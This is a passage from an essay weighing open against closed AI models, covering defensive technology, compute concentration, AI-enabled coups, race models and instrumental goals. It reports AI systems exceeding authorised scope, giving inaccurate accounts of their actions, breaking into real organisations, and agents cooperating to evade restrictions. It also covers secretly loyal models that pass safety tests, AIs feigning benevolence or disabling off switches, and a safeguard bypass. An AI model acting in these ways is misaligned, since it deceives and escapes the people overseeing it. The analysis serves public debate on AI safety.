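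Amodei wants tests before release to settle these questions. Tests can measure how much a model helps somebody make a weapon, but they can't show by themselves whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. That also depends on how many hospitals have updated their software, how quickly factories can produce vaccines and how clean the air is in crowded buildings. The same model could be safe to release if these defenses are strong and very dangerous if they are weak.

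### Buterin's defensive technology

In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up the technologies that help defenders more than attackers. He called this "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for "decentralised" or "differential".

Buterin favours defensive technology partly for political reasons. He argues that people can live safely without a powerful protector when defence is easy, but that when attack is easy they tend to fight one another or live under somebody strong enough to stop the fighting. Defensive technology should therefore appeal to people who support open access because they distrust concentrated power.

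In biology, Buterin's examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and better vaccines. Clean air is particularly useful because it works against airborne viruses that nobody has identified yet. Suppose clean air and other precautions slow the imaginary outbreak described earlier, so that infections double every 20 days instead of every five. After 100 days, about 3,200 people would have caught the virus instead of 100 million, and a vaccine could still prevent most of the harm. An air filter is also of little use to an attacker, unlike most AI that designs drugs.

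In computing, Buterin favours more secure hardware and software that mathematicians or computers can prove to be free of certain flaws. AI could help a great deal because it can write both the programs and the proofs. Biological defences will probably improve more slowly, since people have to install air filters in buildings and somebody has to pay for them. A restaurant that installs them also protects its customers' families and colleagues but can't charge those people, so restaurants will buy fewer filters than society needs. Governments could pay instead, but equipping most buildings would take years, and open models may become dangerous before then.

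These defences might not hold against a superintelligence, which could think of an attack that none of them covers. Buterin also had doubts about relying on many AIs to keep one another in check. His years of trying to stop any one group from dominating Ethereum made him worry that such a balance would be unstable.

In his January 2025 follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin accepted that defensive technology might not be enough if superintelligence arrived within a few years. He suggested making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two, to give everyone time to prepare. Large AI chips would need regular permission from several international bodies to keep running. He designed this to stop any one body from using the system selectively against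 its rivals, but together the bodies could switch off most of the world's AI.

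## Whether openness spreads power and who decides what is beneficial

Like Buterin's plan, most proposals for making AI safe give somebody power over everybody else's AI. Supporters of open access say theirs does the opposite. Publishing a model takes power away from its developer, but that power may go to whoever owns the most computers, not to the public.

### Hardware and the last idea

Bostrom thought openness would make any one developer less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. If everyone knows the same algorithms, nobody can get far ahead by keeping a discovery secret. But developers with more computers can still train larger models and run more copies of them.

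If openness about algorithms leaves hardware to decide who wins the race to superintelligence, that might be an improvement. Bostrom argued that one company could stumble on a crucial algorithm more easily than it could acquire most of the world's computing power. People in many countries own computers, anyone with money can buy more, and governments can partly control the supply. Power after superintelligence arrives would then roughly follow wealth and political power before it. Someone who trusts existing governments and elites more than an AI laboratory might prefer this outcome, but it offers much less to people who have little money or power now.

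Openness could have the opposite effect if the world already has more than enough hardware and superintelligence needs only one more idea. Bostrom illustrated this in a footnote with a model he called too simple to be realistic. In it, each researcher finds each key idea at a steady rate r, and an AI needs k ideas. The chance that a team of n researchers has found them all after y years is (1 − e^(−rny))^k.

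If a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding a particular idea in a given period, a team of ten has about a 63% chance. When the AI needs five ideas and everyone works in secret, the team is about 13,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all five. If the first four are public, the team is less than seven times as likely to find the last one. If a hundred people were also looking for it independently, one of them would find it before the team about ten times out of eleven.

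Openness could help a small group take control of the future, and such a group may represent the public even less than a large company does. Bostrom didn't know in 2017 whether hardware or ideas would be the bottleneck. Since then, the leading developers have spent enormous sums on data centres, which suggests that hardware matters a lot. But a new method could still make much of that hardware unnecessary.

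### Capture by a few and a singleton

Bostrom distinguishes capture of the future by a small group from a "singleton", a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. A worldwide dictatorship would involve both. A democratic world government would be a singleton without capture by a small group, as would a treaty organisation that could settle every major dispute between countries. If five companies divided the world between them and kept competing, a small group would have captured the future without forming a singleton.

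Naam uses "singleton" more narrowly, for a world with one supreme AI. His objections to that world are much weaker against a singleton in which billions of people vote. They still have some force, because a world government that turned bad would have no rivals and its citizens would have nowhere to flee.

Openness makes both dictatorship and strong global coordination less likely, so someone who fears dictatorship but wants coordination has reasons for and against openness. Bostrom wants coordination partly because some technology might favour attackers, and partly because of digital minds, meaning AIs whose welfare might matter morally. Their owners would have an incentive to keep copying them until another copy earned only enough to pay for its electricity and hardware, and the copies might live miserably. A country that passed laws to protect them could lose the business to a country that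 didn't, since software can easily move abroad.

Bostrom tentatively concluded that openness about science and code makes the political problem worse for someone who mainly wants to reduce existential risk. He thought a closer race was easier to defend for someone who cares mostly about people alive today, because it would probably spread the benefits more widely.

### Who owns the models and the machines

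Anyone may download Moonshot's Kimi K3, but very few people own a computer that can run it. Kimi K2, an earlier model in the same series, has about a trillion parameters, which take up about a terabyte of memory at one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so running the model takes at least 13 chips, or in practice 16, in two servers of eight. At $2 an hour per chip, the 16 chips cost $32 an hour, or about $280,000 a year. Compressing the weights can cut the cost, though a larger successor would raise it.

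A hospital could afford that, and several small organisations could share one copy. But someone with a data centre of 100,000 such chips could run more than 6,000 copies at once. The hospital and the data centre's owner would have the same weights, but the owner would have far more power if each copy could do the work of a team of researchers or hackers.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, studied 500 large AI computing systems. Companies' share of these systems' total computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while governments and universities fell behind. About 75% of the computing power was in the United States and 15% in China. A few companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, own the largest sites or are their main users. Bostrom's description of computing power as fairly widely distributed is now much less true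 of the kind needed for leading AI.

The market for using models is also concentrated. Supporters of open weights often mention that three providers account for about 88% of American businesses' use of language models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan uses the figure to argue that a few firms can set prices and dictate terms. He works for Reflection, an American developer of open models that signed the companies' letter in July.

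The 88% figure comes from a 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. Menlo estimated that Anthropic had 40% of the market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, and it combined a survey of a few hundred businesses with its own market model, so the figure is an informed guess. It also gives little information about companies that run open models on their own computers.

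Even so, the estimate describes a concentrated market. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. These three shares give 2,770, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. But none of the three companies has had a secure position so far. Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share had been 50% only two years earlier, which fits Naam's argument that language models don't lock in customers as operating systems do, because switching between them is easy.

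Open models also depend on large companies and rich investors. Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's biggest technology companies, have invested in Moonshot. ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is a major shareholder in Mistral, and Nvidia led a $2 billion investment in Reflection. A hedge fund paid for DeepSeek. These backers can't take back weights that people already have, but they can stop paying for new ones or decide to keep the next model secret.

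Bostrom noted that many people accept openness while AI is weak but expect developers to become more secretive when it gets dangerous. Sutskever planned the same for OpenAI. A promise to share is worth little if the developer can withdraw it just before the most valuable system arrives, so today's open models do little to guarantee that anyone will share a superintelligence.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

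A company or country in the lead could try to make its lead permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that it might buy up minerals, semiconductor materials and good sites for power stations before others realised how valuable these would become. Faster growth would also widen the gap. An economy that is a year ahead of another is about 7% larger if both double every ten years, but 16 times as large if both double every three months.

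A small group could also seize power directly. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought explain how in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coups have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them may refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to take over in August 1991, elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

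The need for helpers is a strong protection against coups. If a coup requires 100 people, and each would independently agree with a probability of 95%, the chance that all of them agree is only 0.6%. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance rises to 60%. Real officers influence one another, so these numbers are only illustrative, but replacing people who might refuse with AI could remove much of this protection.

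Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this might happen. First, a head of government or a general could replace staff and soldiers with AIs that openly obey only that leader. Second, the head of an AI company could secretly train its systems to be loyal to one person, so that military robots pass their safety tests and later carry out a coup. Secretly loyal AIs could also pass on their loyalty if they helped train their successors. Third, a few insiders could keep the best systems to themselves and use their superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design to gain power gradually.

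*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives an example of the last of these, in which a chief executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model, and nobody else knows exactly what it can do. The paper also describes a less deliberate route, in which a government might come to depend on a company's AI for its most important operations until it can no longer realistically refuse what the company wants.

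Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone stage a coup, including the developers' own executives and heads of state. Developers should keep records of how their staff use the strongest models, guard against tampering, and let outsiders check for secret loyalties. They should also share powerful capabilities with several groups, so that no group has them alone. Governments should set rules for their own use of AI, supervise developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one company.

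Some of these measures require much less than open release. Congress, the courts and several competing companies could all have a dangerous capability without every criminal having it too. Open weights would do more to stop insiders from monopolising a model, and would let any researcher check it for a secret loyalty, although nobody yet has a reliable way to find one. But publishing the weights wouldn't stop a president from filling the army with obedient machines. It could even make this easier, because a president with a copy could train it to obey without asking the developer.

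The danger of a coup is a good argument against letting one company or government control a superintelligence in secret, but a weaker argument for giving everyone access to it. The danger also applies to restricted use, because whoever enforces the restrictions will probably have an unrestricted system.

### Who decides what is beneficial

A gatekeeper who allows only beneficial uses has to decide what is beneficial. This is hard even for curing disease, because people disagree about what counts as a disease. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so a medical AI that followed the official list in 1970 would have looked for a cure. People still disagree about abortion drugs, contraception and choosing embryos by their genes, and the gatekeeper would have to allow or refuse each of these.

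People also disagree about who should take part in such decisions. Bostrom noted that technocrats worry about involving the public because they think public debate delayed useful genetically modified crops in Europe. Supporters of direct democracy reply that these questions are too important to leave to programmers, technology executives and government insiders, who may serve their own interests.

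For now, companies and governments decide which uses of AI are beneficial, and they don't always agree. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American Department of Defense use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The department then designated the company a "supply-chain risk" (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Someone who fears AI-enabled coups may be glad that a company could refuse the military. But nobody elected Anthropic, and if it can block a government's use of AI, it could also block uses that voters want.

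A gatekeeper's mistakes are easier to accept if users can challenge them. When Anthropic's filters block a request to Claude Fable 5, the user sees a notice and gets an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8. The company blocks many requests it knows are probably harmless, to leave a margin for safety. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company will keep reducing these errors and invites security researchers to report ways around the filters, but it describes no way for users to appeal a block.

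In a useful appeal, the user would learn why the request was refused, and a person who had no part in that decision could overturn it. The appeal would also have to be quick, since an answer after three weeks would have been almost useless during the attack on Hugging Face. Handling every complaint this way would be expensive for a service with hundreds of millions of users, so a company might offer appeals only for important work, and would then have to decide whose work is important.

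Gatekeepers may also exempt themselves from their own rules. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it disclosed in a 319-page system card that the model would give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic defended them as a way to avoid helping the developers most likely to break its terms.

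Many AI researchers were furious. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, so AI would keep advancing and power would become more unequal. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained that the limits would also hinder people who build AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to allow only beneficial work, since medical research may require advanced AI research.

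By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and said it would make the limits visible, but it did not say it would remove them or follow them itself. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, it has a case for treating itself differently, much as Alexander wanted Dr. Good to keep his lead. But any developer can claim to be more careful, and Bostrom expected most groups to think themselves exceptionally altruistic whether or not they were.

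The critics won because Anthropic had published the policy and someone read it. A less honest company could have left the paragraph out, and its users might never have learned why the answers were bad. Publicity is a weak check on its own. Outside auditors who could see how a developer uses its own models would be a better check, if the developer couldn't choose or dismiss them.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

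Three days after the release, the American government overrode Anthropic's decisions about who could use its models. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, it ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

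Simon Willison ran a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute, and he published the log (Willison, 2026). The 36th greeting got a friendly reply shortly before 10 p.m. in Washington. A minute later, the 37th got a message that the model was not available.

Accounts differ on which part of the Trump administration ordered the suspension. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the White House sent the letter. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the controls to the Commerce Department, which normally administers export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote the letters that relaxed and lifted the controls. The accounts are compatible if the White House made the decision and Commerce had the legal power to carry it out.

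The letter gave no specific reason. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models, had called officials the night before. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify flaws in software. In one case, Fable also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. According to Axios, at least five other companies called officials too. The administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and imposed the controls when it wouldn't. The Next Web also mentions anonymously sourced reports that officials feared a group linked to China would get access.

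Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight series. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. If so, the order took a useful tool away from defenders while attackers could still get the same help elsewhere.

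Officials disagreed. One told Axios that no other model was as dangerous as Mythos, and that any model at its level would have to go through the administration. Another person familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the problem instead of fixing it. Anthropic had a financial interest in getting its product back, so its tests can't settle the dispute. But the government published no evidence that would let outsiders check its claims.

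The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for a group of American organisations. Lutnick wrote in a letter that the company's efforts had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got Fable back the next day. His conditions included proactively detecting and fixing security risks, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable future models. It trained a new filter that stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests for programming help.

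In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. One person told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", even though an executive order by the same president rules out mandatory licensing. Under a formal licensing law, companies would at least know what they had to prove and could challenge a refusal in court. Anthropic asked for something similar, saying the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", a standard that its own users could reasonably ask Anthropic to meet.

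Supporters of open weights can cite this case as evidence that hosted access lasts only as long as both the company and its government allow. A foreign hospital that relied on Fable lost it overnight for reasons unrelated to the hospital. No government could have cut off access to copies of Kimi K3 on private computers. But if Fable had been as dangerous as officials feared, being able to switch it off would have been extremely valuable. Unlike a wrongful suspension, releasing the weights of a superintelligence that should have stayed closed is a mistake nobody can correct.

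Competition also limited the damage. Anthropic's older models kept working, and customers could use models from OpenAI or Google, which supports Naam's view that several closed companies are much safer than one. Competition would not have helped if the government had sent all three companies the same letter. The settlement also brought Anthropic and the government closer together. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend closer supervision as one protection against coups, but they want it to involve more than one part of the government, because one danger they describe is a president who controls both the supervisors and access to the best models.

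### Criticism of both industry camps

Tim Scott thinks the argument between open and closed AI leaves out the most important question. His *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) compares the technology companies' letter on open weights with the AI employees' letter on slowing development.

Scott argues that both letters lead to the same two-tier arrangement. Companies would build customisable models into every part of the economy and public life, while the few that make the most advanced systems would become indispensable for defining the dangers and writing the rules. Neither letter would make those few companies give up much power.

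Scott's criticism is a little unfair to the employees, who were asking for limits on their own employers. A government that slowed down AI development would exercise power over the companies, even if it needed their technical advice. The criticism fits the companies' letter better. Nvidia would sell the chips for open models and Microsoft would rent out the computers, so both could make a lot of money if nobody owned the weights.

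Still, he is right that neither openness nor expert supervision automatically gives the public a say. Being able to download a model doesn't give people a vote on what its developer builds next, and if experts control access instead, the public usually can't vote them out. Giving the public a say would require some form of shared control over the developers and their computers, which neither letter proposes.

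## Whether either policy makes the AI itself friendly

Even if the public could vote on who may use a superintelligence and for what, the system might not do what the voters decided. Rules about access and use work on people, who obey to avoid losing their licence, money or freedom. The control problem concerns what the system does once somebody has switched it on, and changing who uses it, or for what, wouldn't correct a mistaken goal.

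The two policies could still affect the AI indirectly. Openness changes who looks for its flaws and how long its developers have to fix them. Restriction can change the design if the developer builds the limits into the system instead of only writing them into the terms of use.

### What outsiders learn from open weights

Outside researchers have made useful discoveries about alignment by studying open models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models and found that one pattern in a model's internal numbers largely determined whether it refused a request. Removing the pattern made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This helped explain why refusals are so easy to remove, and nobody could have done the experiment through a service that only returns text.

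Some discoveries can be made without access to a model's weights. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, for example that AIs should enslave humans. The effect was strong in GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers. Explaining the effect did require weights. Soligo, Turner and colleagues later studied it inside an open model and found an internal pattern behind the malicious answers.

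Bostrom suggests that outsiders might be especially good at this work because they are less likely to share the developers' optimism about the AI's safety. Developers can fool themselves about an AI's safety more easily than about its abilities, because an AI that can't do mathematics soon gets the wrong answer, while an unsafe one may behave well for years. Safety also benefits everyone, so researchers with no stake in the product may be more willing to work on it than the company's own staff.

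But outsiders who can study an AI can also make it more capable. Bostrom expects openness to speed up other AI research more than safety research, because safety researchers already publish much of their work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence is ten years away and that solving the control problem will take nine. If openness makes capability research 30% faster and safety research 10% faster, superintelligence arrives after about 7.7 years and the safety work finishes after about 8.2. The safety work is then about six months late instead of a year early.

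### Losing the option to pause

Alexander's Dr. Good needed a lead so that he could test his AI before Dr. Amoral launched one. Bostrom adds that part of the control system may depend on details of the finished AI, in which case engineers can't invent or install it until the rest of the system is highly developed. They would then have to stop making the AI smarter until they finish this work.

Suppose a control system takes six months to build, as in Bostrom's example, and a rival is four months behind the leader, roughly the recent gap between the best open and closed models. If the leader pauses to build the control system, the rival will have a working AI at month four. If the rival then spends six months on its own control system, it will finish at month ten, well after the leader. But if it skips that work, it could launch at month four, two months before the leader is ready. To avoid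 falling behind such a rival, the leader would have to launch with only two thirds of the work done, and an unfinished control system may be useless.

The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will skip the safety work. If each has an independent 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 67% with five rivals and 89% with ten. A larger group will also find it harder to agree to wait.

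The safe design may also be permanently slower. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If a developer with ten times its nearest rival's computing power chose the safe design and the rival didn't, the developer's AI would still be ten times slower. With a long enough lead, the developer could use the slow AI for a while, look for ways to speed it up, and try to get other developers to agree not to launch the unsafe kind.

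Competition hasn't yet made pausing impossible. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped certain training for two weeks to improve its isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back one large training run until 28 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company announced the pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. The two-week pause is encouraging, but a six-month pause would be a much greater sacrifice, especially if the winner of the race could expect to dominate the world.

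### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this argument into a mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

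Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 2, the most able team possible leads the least able by twice as much as any team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

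Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI is now riskier in that case, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

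Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, more teams, more enmity and more information all usually make a disaster more likely. Information has this surprising effect because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. But adding teams can reduce the risk when ability matters a great deal and teams know only their own, because the winner will probably be very able and won't have needed to gamble. And when ability and enmity are both low, teams that know everyone's abilities can be safer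 than teams that know only their own.

Publishing an AI's design would probably increase the number of teams, bring their abilities closer together and let each team learn more about the others. In the model, all three usually raise the risk. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. If every team knows everyone's ability, going from two hostile teams to five teams half as hostile raises the risk only from 42% to 45%. So openness might do little harm if it made developers trust one another much more. The technology companies and governments now competing over AI give little sign that it would.

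The percentages mean little. The model assumes that the first AI decides everything, so teams have more reason to gamble than they would if second place were also worth something. It also assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to be slow. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that current methods allow this, and if they are right, even a single team with no rivals would probably fail.

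### Whether many AIs would restrain one another

OpenAI's founders hoped that if one AI went wrong, many others would contain it. Bostrom replies that a balance of power among AIs need not protect people. Many modern humans competed with one another, but this did little to protect the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them.

The AIs might also all go wrong together. If ten AIs with independent designs each have a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw, the chance that all ten have one is one in ten billion. If they are copies of the same design, it is 10%. Open release helps more developers build AIs, but it also makes it easier for them to start from the same code or weights, so Bostrom doesn't know whether openness would make AIs more diverse. Different owners would create some variety by fine-tuning their copies, but a flaw in the original could survive in every version.

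Even AIs without a shared flaw can cause trouble when they interact. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, trading programs helped send American share prices sharply down and back up within about half an hour. Those programs were very simple. Advanced AIs could plan together, perhaps with better ways of reaching agreements than people have, and a coalition could do what none of its members could do alone. The OpenAI agents that got onto the internet in 2026 worked together to break the company's restrictions, whereas supporters of mutual restraint would want such agents to stop one another. However, they all came from one developer, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of how AIs with different makers and goals would behave.

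Bostrom accepts that mutual restraint could work under some assumptions. If developers gave their AIs different goals, and no AI or coalition were strong enough to seize control, the AIs could compete to offer people good deals, as companies do. But companies trade peacefully partly because a state can punish them when they don't. Without such a state, he suggests, the AIs might be more like the great powers of 17th-century Europe, and people like small principalities that hope to survive by joining the winning side.

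A state that polices superintelligent AIs would need to control AIs of its own that are at least as capable. Having many AIs might reduce the number that must be reliable, but it doesn't remove the need to solve the control problem.

### Goertzel and Pitt's nine methods

Goertzel and Pitt did more than most supporters of open AI to explain how their approach might produce a friendly AI. They proposed nine methods, using OpenCog, the open-source AI they were building, as their example. They said some of the methods were generic and others relied on openness, but didn't say which were which.

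Their proposals for design and teaching would work equally well in a closed laboratory. They wanted to build an AI that could use several kinds of ethical knowledge, including memories of similar cases, sympathy with people's feelings, good habits and reasoning from principles. They would teach it in stages, as people teach children, so that it learned to share before learning about abstract justice. They would also give it a stable hierarchy of goals, with a few top goals governing much of what it did. They wanted it to be less like a person in this respect, since people often abuse power when nobody supervises them.

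Another method is to keep the early stages of self-improvement slow and involve people closely. Openness makes this harder, because anyone with a copy of the system can remove the delay. Goertzel and Pitt also recommended developing AGI sooner rather than later, since slower computers would give ethical theory time to keep up. This doesn't depend on openness either. The argument was also stronger in 2012, because they warned that the same ideas would produce faster progress ten years later, and that time has now passed.

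Two of the methods depend on wide participation. One is to connect the AI closely to the "Global Brain" of people, computers and communication networks. The AI could learn ethics from many different people, for example by playing characters in online games and seeing how human players respond. The other is to help people with opposing views reach agreement, using methods like the discussions that helped South Africa end apartheid peacefully. The results would help set the AI's top goals. Millions of people would have to take part, but they wouldn't need the code or the weights, so a company could do all this with a hosted AI. Publishing the system would mainly help outsiders check that the company had used the goals people agreed on.

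Goertzel and Pitt also wanted a community of AGIs with similar ethics, so that if one started to go wrong the others could correct it. A single developer could create such a community, and Bostrom thinks a single developer might be better than several at keeping the members equal, although the members would be more likely to share a flaw. To correct one another well, the AIs should be able to inspect one another's thoughts. This is easier if they store knowledge as explicit statements than if it is spread across billions of trained weights. Goertzel and Pitt admit that the community couldn't correct a member that went through a hard takeoff and changed its values at the same time.

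The remaining method is to develop the ethical theory of AGI alongside the software, using each to revise the other. Openness would let more people contribute to the theory, but someone also has to stop the software from getting too far ahead of it. One possibility is an "AGI Nanny", an AI with the power to watch and police the world until people understand the technology well enough to continue, which is nearly the opposite of giving everyone access. None of the nine methods strictly requires open release, and some would be easier without it.

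### How a harmless goal can become dangerous

Telling an AI to do only beneficial work limits its purpose but not the means it may use. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the likely danger is indifference rather than malice, because an AI may want the resources people live on. They drew on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued that advanced AIs would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and preserve their existing goals. Researchers call these instrumental goals because an AI would pursue them to achieve other goals.

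Suppose an AI's only goal is to cure as many diseases as possible. It expects to cure 100 with the computers it has and 150 with twice as many, so it has a reason to take more computers, even if other people need them. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance its owners will switch it off before it cures anything. Its expected total is then 90, and disabling the switch would raise it to 100. The AI's goal gives it a reason to do both, even if it doesn't fear death or enjoy power.

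An unfriendly AI would have a reason to behave well during testing, since it couldn't achieve its goals if its makers destroyed it. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that unsafe AIs might "mimic safe benevolence until they became powerful". So years of useful medical work would be weaker evidence of friendliness than they seem.

Correcting the goal later might be difficult too. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die. They hope a Friendly AI would protect its good goals in the same way. But an AI with a slightly wrong idea of health, such as one that counts only the absence of disease and ignores what patients want, would have the same reason to refuse a correction.

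A limited task is safer than an open-ended goal. An AI designing one vaccine can stop when it has finished. It can never be completely sure that the vaccine works, so it might still seek more computers for further tests, but its designers could tell it to stop when it is 99% sure and limit its time and computing power. A program that has information only about proteins is safer still, because it has no information about its off switch. Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to avoid the problem by having no goals. In each case, the limits on the task or the system provide the protection, and the good purpose adds very little.

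The argument is weaker if advanced AIs don't single-mindedly maximise anything. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected many AIs to "converge toward a tendency to maximize some goal", and gave the example of AIs that evolve under pressure to reproduce. Developers today train models to be helpful, follow instructions and accept limits. A model trained this way might give as much weight to having permission as to finishing the job. Experiments can partly settle whether it does, and the results from 2026 are mixed.

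### Systems that exceeded their tasks in 2026

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but shelved the model in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in testing than the previous version. In some tests, it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks people had authorised without asking first.

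Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was less likely to give up before finishing a job, but that it sometimes used outside tools and services even when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. A medical agent would face the same conflict. If it couldn't find enough patients for a study, it could get past that obstacle by looking through records it had no permission to read.

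Developers can't assume that good behaviour in one model will carry over to a more capable successor. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But GPT-6.1 Astra then performed worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Press reports did not identify the evaluations.

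On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The incidents went back to April, and malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, the break-ins happened during what should have been a contained exercise.

None of this shows that the models wanted power or were trying to survive. Anthropic's tests already involved hacking, and Anthropic had misconfigured them, so part of the failure was human. GPT-6.1 Astra may have overstepped because its training rewarded finished work too heavily. An inaccurate report of its actions could also be a mistake rather than an attempt to mislead. The public evidence on that model comes from OpenAI's own tests and lacks the figures outsiders would need to judge how often it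 misbehaved.

But the incidents do show that an agent given a legitimate task may still use illegitimate means. Because the weights were closed, OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. It couldn't have deactivated copies on other people's computers. Keeping the weights closed didn't stop either model from misbehaving, though, and the company might not get the chance to switch off a superintelligence.

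### Whether a kind master is still a master

The philosopher Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people shouldn't want the AI even if engineers solve all these problems and it is friendly. He begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if people are lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". A dog with a kind owner may have a very good life, but it runs free only when the owner lets it.

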